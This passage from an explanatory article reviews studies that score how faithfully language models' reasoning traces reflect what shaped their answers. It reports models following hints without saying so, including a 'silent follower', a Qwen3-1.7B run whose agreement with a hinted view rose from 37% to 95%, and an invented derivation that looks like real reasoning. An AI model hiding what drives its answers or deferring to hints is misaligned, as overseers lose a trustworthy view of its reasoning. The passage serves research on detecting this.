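Liu and colleagues also found that less certain answers had higher unfaithfulness. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation between an answer's unfaithfulness and the average entropy of its tokens ranged from 0.330 to 0.796. Part of this correlation probably comes from how the score is defined. If the stated support already makes the answer certain, the rest of the trace can't add information. KL scores are also hard to compare between confident and uncertain answers. The correlation therefore isn't strong evidence that hidden reasoning makes models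 uncertain.

The score had no consistent relationship with correctness. The researchers measured this with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, minus the chance that it scores lower. For the answer's unfaithfulness, delta ranged from −0.12 to 0.25. A model can faithfully report bad reasoning, so this result doesn't count against the score, and correctness can't be used to check whether the score works.

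A more basic limit is that the split leaves out influence that goes straight from the prompt to the answer, because every term conditions on the prompt. Both parts are zero for the silent follower, which always gave the professor's answer after unrelated remarks. Completeness, one of Jia and colleagues' requirements, does address this direct influence.

An experiment by Du and colleagues shows that strong prompts can remove the information that would be divided among the steps. They gave 100 stories to Qwen3-1.7B, with or without a hint that the author was not in the wrong. Most readers had judged that the author was. The hint raised the model's rate of agreement with the hinted view from 37% to 95%, and lowered the share of traces with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%.

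Even when a trace carries information, dividing that information among the steps can fail to reveal a hint that shaped the trace. In the trigonometry example, a graph of the invented derivation could look just like a graph of a real one and have an answer unfaithfulness close to zero.
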